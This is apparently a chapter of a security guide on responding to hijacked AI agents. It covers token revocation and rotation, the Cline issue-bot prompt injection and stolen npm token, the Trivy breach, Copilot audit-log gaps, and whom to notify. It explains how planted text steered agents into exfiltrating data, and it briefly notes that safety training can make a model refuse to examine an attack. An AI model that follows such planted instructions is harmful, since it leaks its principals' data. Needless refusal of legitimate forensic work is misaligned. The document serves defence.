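The evidence for these ratings is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and saw its tools carry out calls that went beyond the task. They only inspected the code for CrewAI and AutoGen, and only read the specification for MCP. In a separate comparison of security standards, they rate MCP differently on rotation, revocation and record-keeping, so those three ratings are doubtful. The finding about the frameworks is firmer because Mellafe Zuvic independently found no default check on the values of tool calls in an overlapping set of frameworks. None of the three frameworks is presented as controlling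 access, which is left to the developer, who may not realise it.

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools. Whenever one agent delegates a task to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only that task, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks every call without consulting a model. In their simulation, a hijacked second agent could take only a few actions, which depended on the task and not on the size of the organisation. A shared credential extends every agent's reach to each new system that a firm connects, whereas the broker allows access to a new system only when someone delegates a task that needs it.

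A check took 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so speed is no reason to skip it. In a test, the broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. But it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the identity of the token's agent. Dantuluri and Sundi had expected this, because the design assumes that outsiders cannot obtain that identity. If an attacker can get a hijacked agent to give up both its identity and its token, responders have to count everything the token allowed as within the attacker's reach.

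## Whether revoking and rotating credentials shuts the attacker out

At 3:10 on Thursday afternoon, Larkmoor's administrator revokes the assistant's grant in the mail provider's settings. The connector renewed its access token at 2:50, and the token lasts an hour. Anyone with a copy may still be able to open the mailbox until 3:50, even though the settings page shows that the assistant no longer has access.

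Forty minutes is a fairly small gap. A larger one opens when a firm revokes the wrong credential, as Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, did in February 2026 when it deleted the wrong token. A larger gap also opens when a firm replaces a secret while the attacker can still read the replacement, as the security company Aqua may have done a few weeks later.

### What each action stops

Product menus use words such as "disconnect", "remove" and "sign out" for quite different operations. The table gives the usual effects, though services differ.

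| Action | What it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the connector in the assistant's settings | The agent's own use of the service | The grant and its tokens, unless the vendor also revokes them |
| Revoke the grant at the connected service | New tokens under that consent | An access token until it expires, grants to other applications, fixed keys |
| Revoke a refresh token | Renewals with that token | The current access token, and sometimes other tokens from the same grant |
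| End sessions | Browsers and apps that are already signed in | Connector grants at some services, app passwords, fixed keys |
| Reset the password | New logins with the old password | Many OAuth grants, because the connector never used the password |
| Disable the agent's identity | New sign-ins by that agent | Access tokens it already has, and anything it opens with a person's grant or a fixed key |

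Deleting the connector is the step most easily mistaken for full revocation. It removes the link from the assistant, but the mail provider may still have the grant on record and, if so, would accept a copied refresh token. A careful vendor revokes the tokens at the same time, using the procedure in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), which was designed partly for users who uninstall an application.

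Larkmoor can't use that procedure itself because the request has to come from the application that received the token, and if the application has its own credentials, it must present those too. The firm can ask the assistant's vendor to send the request, or revoke the grant on the mail provider's settings page. Using the settings page is better in an emergency because it doesn't depend on the vendor answering.

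It also matters which token is revoked. Under the standard, a server that revokes a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. When a server revokes an access token, it is allowed to revoke the refresh token too but doesn't have to. Someone who revokes only the access token may therefore leave a working refresh token, which the attacker can use to get a new access token a minute later.

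### How long an access token outlives its revocation

After a revocation, a token that is only a reference fails the next time the service looks it up, but a self-contained token still passes the service's own check.

Let *r* be the time of revocation, *x* the time at which the token expires, and *d* the delay before the service learns of the revocation. Access then ends at the earlier of two times:

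access ends at min(*x*, *r* + *d*)

If the service never checks, *d* has no limit and access ends at *x*, when the token expires. At Larkmoor that is 15:50, 40 minutes after the revocation at 15:10. In the worst case, the token is renewed just before the revocation and access lasts another full hour.

The companies' own documentation gives these default lifetimes:

| Service | Access token | Refresh token |
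|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 hour | Usually no fixed end, but it lapses after six months without use |
| Microsoft Entra | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | 90 days, and each use brings a new one |
| GitHub Apps acting for a user | 8 hours | 6 months |

Revoking the grant matters much more than the hour of access that may remain afterward, as the right-hand column shows. An attacker with a valid refresh token could keep reading the mailbox for months.

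A service can shorten the gap by asking the authorization server whether a token is still active. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes this query, which also returns what the token permits and who authorised it, and which works for self-contained tokens too. A service that asks at every request closes the gap almost completely but sends an extra message each time. If it stores the answer for five minutes to reduce traffic, a revoked token may still work during those five minutes.

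With continuous access evaluation, the authorization server notifies the service when an account's access changes. Microsoft Entra, for example, notifies services such as Exchange Online when an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes all its refresh tokens. The service then refuses the existing access token and sends the application back to Entra. Microsoft says this can take up to 15 minutes. Because these tokens no longer depend on expiry for safety, Microsoft lets them remain valid for up to 28 hours. Microsoft doesn't list withdrawing one application's grant among the events that trigger a notification, so an administrator who needs to cut off access quickly may have to revoke all the user's refresh tokens.

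*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for that broader step. A firm's security software would send the request to an authorization server, which would revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new sign-in before issuing more. Responders would not have to visit a settings page at every connected service, but the proposal was still a draft in February 2026, and few firms can count on their services supporting it.

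Lodderstedt and colleagues write that the existing standard isn't generally meant as a countermeasure against stolen tokens. It was meant for cleaning up tokens that nobody needs. The server returns the same success code for an invalid token as for one it has just cancelled. In an emergency, the assistant's vendor could submit an old token by mistake and get a success code while the live token still works.

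For Larkmoor's mailbox, the remaining 40 minutes matter only if someone copied the token. The firm doesn't yet know whether anyone did, so it should treat ten to four as the time the mailbox becomes safe.

### The wrong token at Cline

Cline's coding assistant is open-source and had more than five million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI bot to the project's GitHub page to sort issues, the public posts in which users report bugs or ask for features. The bot ran Anthropic's Claude with access to a command line. Its software copied the title of each issue straight into the model's instructions, so anyone with a GitHub account could give the bot instructions by opening an issue.

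Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tried it on a copy of the project, and Claude followed the planted instructions in every test (*Clinejection*, 2026).

According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the bot's own permissions only let it read the code and write to issues. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to avoid repeating work, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An outsider who controlled the bot could replace files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the publishing tokens. In a reach graph, the cache is an edge that would not appear in any list of the bot's permissions. The nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because the software libraries tied them to the publisher or the package and did not distinguish test versions from ordinary ones.

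Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began to rotate its publishing tokens. It rotated the tokens for two libraries of editor extensions without trouble, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked the organisation's token page on npm, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

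The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline's npm and OpenVSX accounts, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had rotated all its credentials and that every earlier token was now invalid.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. GitHub's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records only one change from the previous release, an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the developer's machine. The security company StepSecurity detected the release at 3:40, according to its report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23, marked the altered one as deprecated at 11:30, and revoked the right token. StepSecurity counted about 4,000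 downloads of the altered package in those eight hours, The Hacker News (2026) reports.

Most accounts rate the harm as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the installation didn't start its background service. That was luck, since the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that steals passwords.

Cline wrote to Khan the same day to correct its earlier messages, saying it should have looked into the warning more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete". The correction mentions only the rotation of 9 February and says that the exposed token stayed active afterwards. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports a second rotation on 11 February, but Cline's account is more reliable because the company could see its own records and was admitting a mistake. The attacker on 17 February must have used a token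 stolen earlier, because Cline had already removed the bot. Snyk instead writes that the attacker exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure.

How the thief got the token is less certain. Khan found strange failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had published. Khan called the issue bot the most obvious way in but did not claim proof. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained planted instructions. Whoever opened it used an account name that imitated one of GitHub's own, and had apparently copied the technique from a test project that Khan had left public. So somebody did attack the bot a few days before the nightly jobs began to fail. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the same person published the package three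 weeks later. That is plausible, but it rests on the sequence of events.

The Cline case is evidence against treating a hijack only as a flaw in a program. Cline fixed the flaw in half an hour, but the attacker came back with a token that the fix didn't affect. The case is also evidence against treating a hijack as an account compromise but responding carelessly. Cline rotated its credentials and checked the result, but it checked in a place that couldn't show that the exposed token still worked. A single harmless request to npm with that token would have revealed the mistake, because npm would have accepted the request.

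### Trivy's staggered rotation

Trivy is a free program from Aqua that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 27 February 2026 an attacker exploited a misconfigured job in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub and stole a powerful token. Published accounts of the theft don't describe a hijacked agent, so the case is relevant here only as evidence about rotation.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials. On 19 March the attacker returned and published an altered version of Trivy that stole secrets from the machines of people who ran it. Microsoft (2026) traces the second attack to access left over from the first.

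Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the attacker still had access because the rotation was not comprehensive and left some credentials valid. The project's advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), adds that Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at once. The work took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets. The advisory presents this as a possibility, and nobody has published evidence that it happened.

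If Aqua missed a credential, it needed a more complete list of credentials to replace. If the attacker read the replacements, even a complete list would have failed, because the attacker would have obtained the new credentials during the rotation.

Someone with the right token could have read new secrets easily enough. A build system passes secrets to its jobs, so anyone who can edit a job can make it send those secrets elsewhere. Aqua reports that the attacker tried this in other Aqua projects, using the compromised service account to add jobs designed to steal more credentials.

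The corrected version of BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) puts Aqua's rotation of the stolen token at about 06:08 on 28 February. The original version said Aqua had most likely never replaced the token, leaving it valid for 20 more days. Khan then noticed that a scheduled job that updates Trivy's vulnerability data had failed six times in a row, starting on 28 February, and had worked again at 18:06 UTC on 1 March. The job most likely failed because the token had been replaced and nobody had yet given the job the new one. The corrected article does not establish how the attacker got back in.

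The failures therefore show that Aqua changed the token and that the change interrupted one of its regular updates for about 36 hours. At least 33 automated jobs across the organisation used that token. The failures may also indicate that Aqua replaced its credentials at different times, since this token changed on 28 February, while the advisory dates the rotation after the disclosure of 1 March.

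The attacker returned on 22 March, after Aqua believed it had contained the second attack, and used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials to publish two more altered versions on Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software. Proulx had listed the Docker Hub login among the secrets exposed to the altered build of 19 March, so the attacker may have obtained the credentials in the second breach. Proulx also found that Aqua had not replaced the 2019 key that signs some of its packages.

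### Revoke whatever can read the replacements

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) draws a short rule from these events: revoke all credentials simultaneously before issuing replacements.

The reason is easy to write down. Suppose an exposed credential *o* can read the place where the firm will keep a new secret *n*. If *o* works at any moment after the firm puts *n* there, the attacker may obtain *n*, and the replacement is no better than the secret it replaced. So for every such pair

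end of access with *o* < time of issuing *n*

An attacker's access can continue after somebody clicks "revoke", because a self-contained token works until it expires. If the token has 40 minutes left and the firm saves a new password 20 minutes later, the attacker can use the token to read it. The firm has to wait for the token to expire before saving the new password, or save it somewhere the token can't open.

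This version is less disruptive than Docker's because only the credentials that can read others' replacements have to be revoked first. A key that only prints courier labels can't read any replacements, so it can wait until the urgent work is done. But the firm has to know which credentials can read replacements, and some are easy to overlook, such as a mailbox that receives password-reset links or a nightly backup of the firm's settings. Where two credentials can read each other's replacements, the firm has to revoke both before it replaces either. A firm that isn't sure what each credential can access should follow Docker's version.

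When engineers replace a key as part of routine maintenance, they create the new one, move every program over to it and delete the old one last, so that nothing stops working. After a theft, this order gives the attacker the whole changeover period to look for the new key while the old one still works.

The other half of the rule is to test that the old credential fails. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, makes the same demand in its account of the Trivy attacks: responders should be able to prove that the attacker cannot reuse the same credential tomorrow. The test has a few conditions:

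- It has to use the exposed credential itself. Cline's management page described a set of tokens that didn't include the one that mattered.
- It has to go to the service where the attacker would use the credential. An authorization server may report a token as revoked while the mail service still accepts it.
- A second request, with a credential that should work, rules out a network fault as the reason for the refusal.
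- A repeat an hour later catches servers that were slow to hear about the revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that some may know about it before others.

To test whether an old secret still works, the developer has to keep a copy until the service rejects it, preferably in a password manager that the agent never used. Saving the copy adds little risk because the attacker already has the secret, and without it the developer has to rely on the settings page to know that the secret was revoked.

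### Larkmoor's Thursday afternoon

The database password still comes first, but the developer can change it in two steps, switching off the old login immediately and creating the new one later, once no exposed credential gives access to it. The old password was in a settings file at the code host. If the new one goes into the same file while the assistant's old key still works, a thief with that key can read the new password too.

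| Time | Step | Reason for the order |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Switch off the leaked database login | The stranger has the password |
| 15:10 | Revoke the mailbox grant, disable the assistant's account in the document store, delete the code host's key | All three can read places where the firm keeps secrets |
| 15:15 | Delete the old backup-storage key | Tonight's backup will contain the new settings |
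| 15:20 | Try the old login and both old keys | All three should fail |
| 15:25 | Create the new database password and backup key, and store them outside the code | The exposed readers at the code host are gone |
| 15:55 | Replace the courier, web host and newsletter keys, and reset the payroll password | These services confirm changes by email, and the mailbox token expired at 15:50 |
| Friday | Replace the four remaining keys, including the one for the accounting system | The code host's log shows that nobody opened the files containing them |

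The rule's only change to the firm's plan is to move the replacement of the backup-storage key forward from Friday, which takes ten minutes. The firm had left that key until Friday because the code host's log shows no sign that anyone opened the file containing it. But if the log has a gap, a thief with the key could read Thursday night's backup and find the new database password in it.

The administrator can't test the mailbox token because only the vendor's connector ever held it, so they ask the vendor to try it after 15:50 and check the mail provider's log for later requests made under the assistant's grant. None of this removes instructions that the outsider may have left in the assistant's memory, which would take effect again with the new tokens.

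### The price of revoking broadly

Between 15:05 and 15:25, Larkmoor's order system can't open the customer database, and the bookkeeper writes two orders on paper. A firm of twelve can tolerate that. The same outage would be serious at a hospital or a payment company, which also may not know in advance which programs will stop, as Aqua's failing job suggests.

Revoking a credential breaks more jobs when more programs share it. A team that expects 33 jobs to break will want to move them over one by one, but a slow changeover gives the attacker time to read the new secrets. Aqua hasn't said why its rotation took days, so this explanation is a guess, but any firm with a widely shared token has to choose between breaking many jobs at once and giving the attacker that time.

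Revoking all of a person's tokens is blunter still. If Larkmoor's administrator cancelled all the manager's tokens, the assistant, her phone, her laptop and the service she uses to sign documents would all lose access to the mailbox. She would spend part of the afternoon signing in again. That is reasonable if the firm suspects a copied token and the mail service reacts quickly only to a full revocation. It is excessive if the firm has good evidence that the attacker hijacked the assistant through planted text and the assistant is already paused.

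If the old key can't be used to read its replacement, the firm can issue the new key first and delete the old one minutes later. Larkmoor could do this with its payment provider on Friday to keep the checkout open. This would give a thief a few extra minutes with the old key, which is acceptable for a key that, according to the log, nobody has opened, but not for the database login, whose password is in a stranger's inbox.

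Firms can also rehearse by having a developer replace each shared key once during a quiet week and note what stops working. The firm will then have a list of dependent programs before it urgently needs one.

### A separate identity for each agent

Most of these problems come from shared credentials. Cutting off Larkmoor's assistant interferes with the manager's mail grant and the developer's key, but nobody noticed when the administrator disabled the assistant's own account in the document store.

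The Cline and Trivy incidents both support the case for separate identities. Khan recommends that Cline publish its nightly releases under a different name with separate credentials. A token stolen from the nightly job could then have published only test versions. For Trivy, Proulx points to a single token with write access across many projects, which let the attacker use one theft to attack through several channels. If each of the 33 jobs had held its own narrowly scoped token, replacing the stolen one would probably have interrupted only one job, and Aqua would have had less reason to replace it slowly.

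With separate identities, three agents with access to four services need twelve credentials, where a shared arrangement might need four. A longer list makes it easier to delete the wrong entry, as Cline did with far fewer credentials. Each credential needs a label showing which agent uses it, who looks after it and where the firm stores it. Separate identities also don't protect secrets that an agent has read.

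Automated jobs can avoid most of the bookkeeping by using short-lived credentials. After the attack, Cline moved its npm publishing to a method in which GitHub confirms the identity of a particular job and npm accepts a short-lived credential for that job alone. This leaves no permanent token in the settings to be stolen or overlooked during a rotation. An attacker who controls the job while it runs could still publish, so the method limits how long a stolen credential is useful but doesn't prevent the hijack.

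Switching to short-lived credentials also helps only if the firm disables the old kind. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that package maintainers should turn on the new method and switch off publishing with traditional tokens. If Cline had adopted short-lived credentials on 9 February but left the old kind enabled, the token that its staff couldn't see would still have worked on the 17th.

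## Whether the logs can show what was taken

Replacing credentials stops further theft, but Larkmoor has to rely on logs to find out what the outsider obtained besides the contracts and the settings file. Other companies keep most of those logs.

### Three sets of records

The agent's history contains the user's prompts, the documents the agent read and the tools it called. It is the only record that connects a request to the task behind it. The identity provider's log covers sign-ins, consents and newly issued tokens, so it can show when an unfamiliar application gained access. The connected services' own logs record the data each service returned, including data returned to a thief who used a copied token without going through the agent.

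Joined together, Larkmoor's records for Tuesday afternoon look like this:

| Time | Agent's history | Identity provider | Connected service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Manager asks for a comparison | | |
| 14:02:09 | Opens the supplier's file | Token issued to the assistant's own account | Document store: read by the assistant |
| 14:02:21 | Searches mail for contracts | Token renewed at 13:50 under the manager's grant | Mail: search by the manager |
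| 14:02:38 | Opens the settings file | No entry, because the key is fixed | Code host: read by the developer |
| 14:02:55 | Sends a message | Same token as the search | Mail: message sent by the manager |
| 14:03:10 | Opens last year's file and answers | Same token as the first file | Document store: read by the assistant |

The assistant appears in the logs under three names. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's guide, warns that when an agent uses a person's delegated credentials, services record its actions under that person's name. Larkmoor therefore needs a list of the assistant's credentials before it searches, or it will miss the entries under the developer's name. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends matching people by a permanent user identifier, because email addresses can change.

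Investigators also need to convert times to one time zone and allow a few seconds for clocks that are out of sync. Even then, if the manager had two conversations open at 14:02, the mail log might not show which one caused the search. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracing, in which each agent or tool passes the next one an identifier shared by every step of the job. A firm has to set this up before a hijack.

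### What the agent's history should contain

CoSAI lists twelve fields that an AI system should record. The right-hand column gives the question each could help answer after a hijack.

| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | When did each step happen? |
| Identity | Which person or program acted? |
| Prompt text | What did the user ask for? |
| Completion text | What did the model write, and did it include private data? |
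| Retrieved documents | What did the agent read, and which document carried the planted text? |
| Tool calls | What did the agent do, and where did it send things? |
| Trace or session ID | Which steps belong together? |
| Token usage (the amount of text processed) | Did the agent read or write far more than the task required? |
| Model name and version | Which model was running, and had the firm approved it? |
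| Latency | Did a response take unusually long? |
| Confidence score | Was the model unusually unsure of its output? |
| Drift metrics | Have inputs and outputs changed over time? |

The first seven items matter most in a theft investigation. The last few are more useful for spotting overload or poisoned training data. The history has to include the values that the agent gave each tool as well as the tool names, because "sent an email" doesn't identify the recipient or the attachments.

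Investigators can't recover a missing record of events by repeating the request, because a planted instruction that worked once may fail the next time. CoSAI therefore wants firms to preserve the model's raw output, and Meghnagi and colleagues rely on logs to reconstruct events.

If investigators use another AI model to read the logs, the planted text in them could steer its analysis, so CoSAI suggests running such tools in isolation. Meghnagi and colleagues add that a model's safety training may make it refuse to examine an attack.

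### Telling the outsider's requests from the manager's

The contract search used the assistant's usual token, scope and servers, so checking the logs for known attacker addresses would find nothing. The evidence that the manager didn't want the contracts is in the rest of the session.

The order of the steps is one clue. To compare two files, the assistant should have opened both and then answered, but it searched the mailbox and the code host in between. Meghnagi and colleagues include unusual sequences of tool calls among the signs worth monitoring. An unusual sequence is weak evidence on its own, because agents often take unexpected steps, and a careful assistant might search the mailbox for the supplier's covering note.

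The settings file is better evidence, since the assistant has no reason to open it when comparing lighting parts. The outgoing address adds to this evidence because Larkmoor had never written to it. But the manager contacts new people every week, so a new address would mean little without the contracts attached.

This works because the manager's request was narrow. If she had told the assistant to "deal with my inbox", a search for contracts and an email to a stranger could both have been part of the job. Investigators would then have to read the email and find the text that prompted it.

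### What investigators could see in real cases

In the Drift theft, the thieves deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but Larsen and colleagues found that this left the logs intact. Salesforce's logs could show what the Drift connection's user had done and which queries it had run. Victims could also ask Salesforce for the thieves' exact queries. Some counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a database, and others requested the records themselves.

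Google also published 20 network addresses, 18 of them exits from Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Some of the thieves' programs connected under distinctive names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Victims could search their logs for both because the thieves had used the stolen tokens on the thieves' own machines. A hijacked agent would have left the queries in the log but no unfamiliar address.

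Vercel found the accounts missing from its first list of victims partly by checking its records of who had read environment variables. Read records are more useful here than sign-in records because they show which item someone opened.

Cline searched carefully but drew too broad a conclusion. On 11 February it told Khan that it had audited every release between 21 December and 9 February. Every editor extension and all 41 npm releases matched a tagged version of the source code. Cline concluded that nobody had published an unauthorised release and that users needed to take no action. It was apparently right that there had been no unauthorised release, but a stolen token that nobody has used yet leaves no trace in a list of releases. The nightly build records were a better place to look because they contained the strange failures that Khan had pointed out two days earlier.

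After the thief used the token, the npm records showed that the new release was unusual. Earlier releases came from an automated process, with a signed record of their source and build. StepSecurity noticed that version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Outside investigators then used an AI tool to search the project's history and quickly found the issue that contained the planted text. A researcher's test can look much like an attack in the logs, and the investigators later had to add a clarification to *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* because two of the accounts involved belonged to Khan.

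In two of the connector demonstrations, EchoLeak and AgentFlayer, the user's own software sent the data out, so a firm's web log might contain the requests. These could easily look harmless, because they went to Microsoft servers and encryption often hides everything in a web address except the server's name. The log would contain nothing from ShadowLeak, which sent its data from OpenAI's servers.

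A ShadowLeak victim would depend on the provider's records. According to the security vendor Enkrypt AI, ChatGPT Enterprise logs include queries to connected apps and their results. Those entries could show which emails an agent read, but proving what data left would also require the web addresses it opened. Since December 2025, customers have been able to export the logs as files that nobody can alter, usually within minutes of an event, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024).

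### The missing Copilot entries

An empty log is reassuring only if the system would have recorded the access. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording in the audit log that it had opened the file. Korman noticed the problem when it happened by chance, and could also cause it deliberately by asking Copilot for a summary that didn't link to the file.

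Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* dates the full fix to 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but issued no public vulnerability number, and it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a retest after the fix. Copilot summarised a file without linking to it, and the audit record listed the file. This was a single test, but it independently supports Microsoft's statement that the gap was closed.

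For an incident before 18 August 2025, a missing entry is therefore poor evidence that Copilot did not open a file. Even now, investigators can still miss Copilot's reads if they search only for "FileAccessed", the event Microsoft logs when a person opens a file. When Copilot opens a file for a user, Microsoft logs a "CopilotInteraction" instead.

Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, had a separate logging gap. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft failed to log four kinds of change to an agent. One removed the requirement to sign in, and another turned off the recording of conversations. An intruder with editing rights could have made both changes, published the agent and questioned it anonymously without leaving an audit record.

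Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, but in November Datadog found that two of the four changes were again missing from the log. Logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, suggests using sign-in records and the log of requests to Microsoft's data interface as a fallback. These show who was using Copilot Studio, but not what they changed.

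### How long two assistants keep their records

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Start of recording | Automatic where the firm has auditing on | Events and sessions on users' machines: only once the firm enables the Compliance API |
| Events | 180 days by default | Six years through the API, or the last 180 days through an export button |
| Prompts and answers | Copies in the user's mailbox | Chats: until someone deletes them or the firm's own time limit expires |
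| Files and tools | Resources Copilot accessed, with the type of access | Tool calls in agent sessions: six years by default on users' machines, no fixed period in the cloud |
| Export | Microsoft's Purview portal | Compliance API |

The consultancy EPC Group notes that records of mailbox access can last a year under Microsoft's higher audit tier, twice as long as Copilot's own records. After eight months, an investigator might see that someone under the manager's name read a message, but have no Copilot record to show whether the assistant did it. Copilot's records also include a flag for attempted jailbreaks, but it describes the user's prompt, so it may stay off when the instructions arrive in a document.

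For Claude, Anthropic's *Visibility* advises customers to turn recording on before staff get access, because they can't recover earlier activity afterwards. The event log available through the export button contains sign-ins, uploads and conversation identifiers, but Anthropic's *Access audit logs* lists no event for a tool call. To see tool calls, firms need the session transcripts. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes these transcripts, which are still in beta and contain prompts, responses and tool activity from Claude's agents for office work and programming.

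These transcripts omit the definitions of the tools. If an outsider planted instructions in a tool's description, the transcript would show the agent's strange behaviour but not the instructions that caused it, so the firm would need its own copy of the description. Some log entries are also easy to misread. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* explains that a "viewed" event means an app loaded something, not that a person looked at it, and that an action under a user's name may come from one of Anthropic's own processes.

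A firm may have reasons to keep less log data than an investigator would like. Prompts often contain personal data, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls and a time limit on storage. Office 365 for IT Pros passes on a law firm's warning that if records show Copilot opened certain files, an opponent in a lawsuit could demand those files.

### Larkmoor's search

A message the assistant read counts as taken only if a later step sent its content to an outsider. A thief with a copied token gets the content just by reading the message, so Larkmoor has to search the logs for requests that didn't come from the assistant as well as for what the assistant sent.

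1. **Export the logs**, starting with those that expire soonest. The developer saves each file with its source, the search settings, the time and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Staff leave the assistant's old chats alone, since deleting one could destroy its content.
2. **Set the period.** It starts at 14:02 on Tuesday, when the assistant opened the supplier's file. It ends for each exposed credential when that credential stopped working, so at 15:50 on Thursday for the mailbox token.
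3. **List the assistant's steps** in every session during that period, and mark those that don't fit what the user asked for.
4. **Match each step to a service's log.** Entries without a partner need an explanation.
5. **Check every way out**, including sent mail, newly shared files and web addresses that the assistant opened.
6. **Look inside the systems that exposed secrets open**, since a thief could have used those secrets without the assistant.

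Larkmoor gives each item one of three verdicts. "Shown taken" requires a record of the item leaving or a copy of what left. "Shown not taken" requires a log that would have recorded any access, that covers the whole period and every route to the item, and that the outsider could not have altered. Anything else is "unknown".

| Item | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Attached to the message in the Sent folder | Shown taken |
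| Settings file and its database password | Attached to the same message | Shown taken |
| Other files at the code host | The log covers single files and whole copies, and shows only the settings file | Shown not taken |
| Other documents in the shared folders | The store's log shows reads of the two specifications only, and no new sharing | Shown not taken |
| Payroll records | No password reset and no login during the period | Shown not taken |
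| Other messages, including three with working keys | 43 requests in Tuesday's mail log, 40 in the assistant's history | Unknown |
| Customer database | The login record goes back only 24 hours | Unknown |

The three unmatched mail requests came from the vendor's servers, so they are probably retries. But the mail log doesn't record which messages were requested, and the firm can't rule out another explanation.

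The gap in the database record is more serious. The record begins on Wednesday afternoon, about a day after the stranger received the password. Every login since then came from the firm's own web server, but a thief would probably have tried the password soon after receiving it, before the record begins.

### Whether "unknown" should count as taken

Google took the cautious view after the Drift theft. Larsen and colleagues told every organisation that had connected Drift to another platform to consider its data compromised, without waiting for evidence from its logs. Meghnagi and colleagues likewise want responders to ask both what the attacker did and what the hijacked session could reach. The best argument for this view is that treating "unknown" as safe would reward poor logging, because the firm with the worst logs would have the least to fix.

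The opposing argument is that this can make a small theft look huge. Larkmoor's mailbox contains 18,400 messages, but only three requests are in doubt. Vercel told customers to treat all readable variables as potentially exposed and replace them, but it described accounts as compromised only when its investigation had identified them.

How much an empty log should reassure anyone depends on its coverage. Let *p* be the chance, judged before looking, that someone took an item, and *q* the chance that the log would have recorded it. If the log shows nothing, the remaining chance is

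*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose Larkmoor puts *p* at 20% for the customer database. If a log that would catch 95% of intrusions shows none, *p* falls to about 1%. If the log would catch only half, *p* falls to 11%, and if it doesn't cover the time in question, *p* stays at 20%. Because the firm has to guess the initial *p*, the result is a guide to how much the log matters and doesn't measure the risk.

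For secrets, the cautious view is clearly right, because Larkmoor can replace the three keys in the mailbox in half an hour and being wrong about them could be expensive. The dispute is harder to settle for customer records and old correspondence, which nobody can replace. Larkmoor should keep the verdict "unknown" for these and record which log was missing, since calling them "taken" would overstate the evidence and leaving them out of the findings would hide a real possibility. It can also ask the assistant's vendor for the server records of the three unmatched requests. If those requests were retries of searches already in the history, most of the mailbox can move to "shown not taken".

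## Who should be told, and on how much evidence

By four o'clock on Thursday, Larkmoor has cut off the outsider's access to its services but has not yet written to anyone outside the firm. It knows the outsider has the contracts and the database password, but not whether they logged in to the customer database on Tuesday night. It may never find out, because the login record for that night is gone. If the firm waits for proof, some people will hear too late to protect themselves, but writing to every customer at once may frighten them over something that never happened.

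The amount of evidence needed before notifying someone depends on what they can do with the notice and how much trouble a false alarm would cause.

### What each recipient can do

The operator of a connected service, such as Larkmoor's mail provider, should be told first and on the least evidence. It may have the only useful logs, as Salesforce did when it could give Drift's customers the thieves' exact queries. It can cancel tokens without waiting for the agent's vendor. Larkmoor can search one mailbox for messages to the stranger's address, but the mail provider can also check whether the assistant's software has written to that address from anyone else's mailbox.

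A false alarm does little harm if the operator only checks its logs, but much more if the operator cuts off a connection. During the Drift theft, Salesforce temporarily disabled all of Salesloft's connections, including those for other products. In a status page notice, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), Salesloft advised customers to import their contacts from spreadsheet files in the meantime.

The administrator of the affected account can revoke grants, change settings and recognise activity that doesn't belong. At Larkmoor the administrator already knows. But suppose an employee of a larger company connects a personal agent to their work mailbox, and the agent's vendor discovers a hijack. If the vendor tells only the employee, the company's administrator may never learn that the connection existed.

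The people whose data the agent could read have the fewest options. They can't check a log or revoke a token, but they can change a password, watch their bank account or distrust a caller who quotes their contract. They need to know which data is involved, because a vague warning worries them without giving them anything to do.

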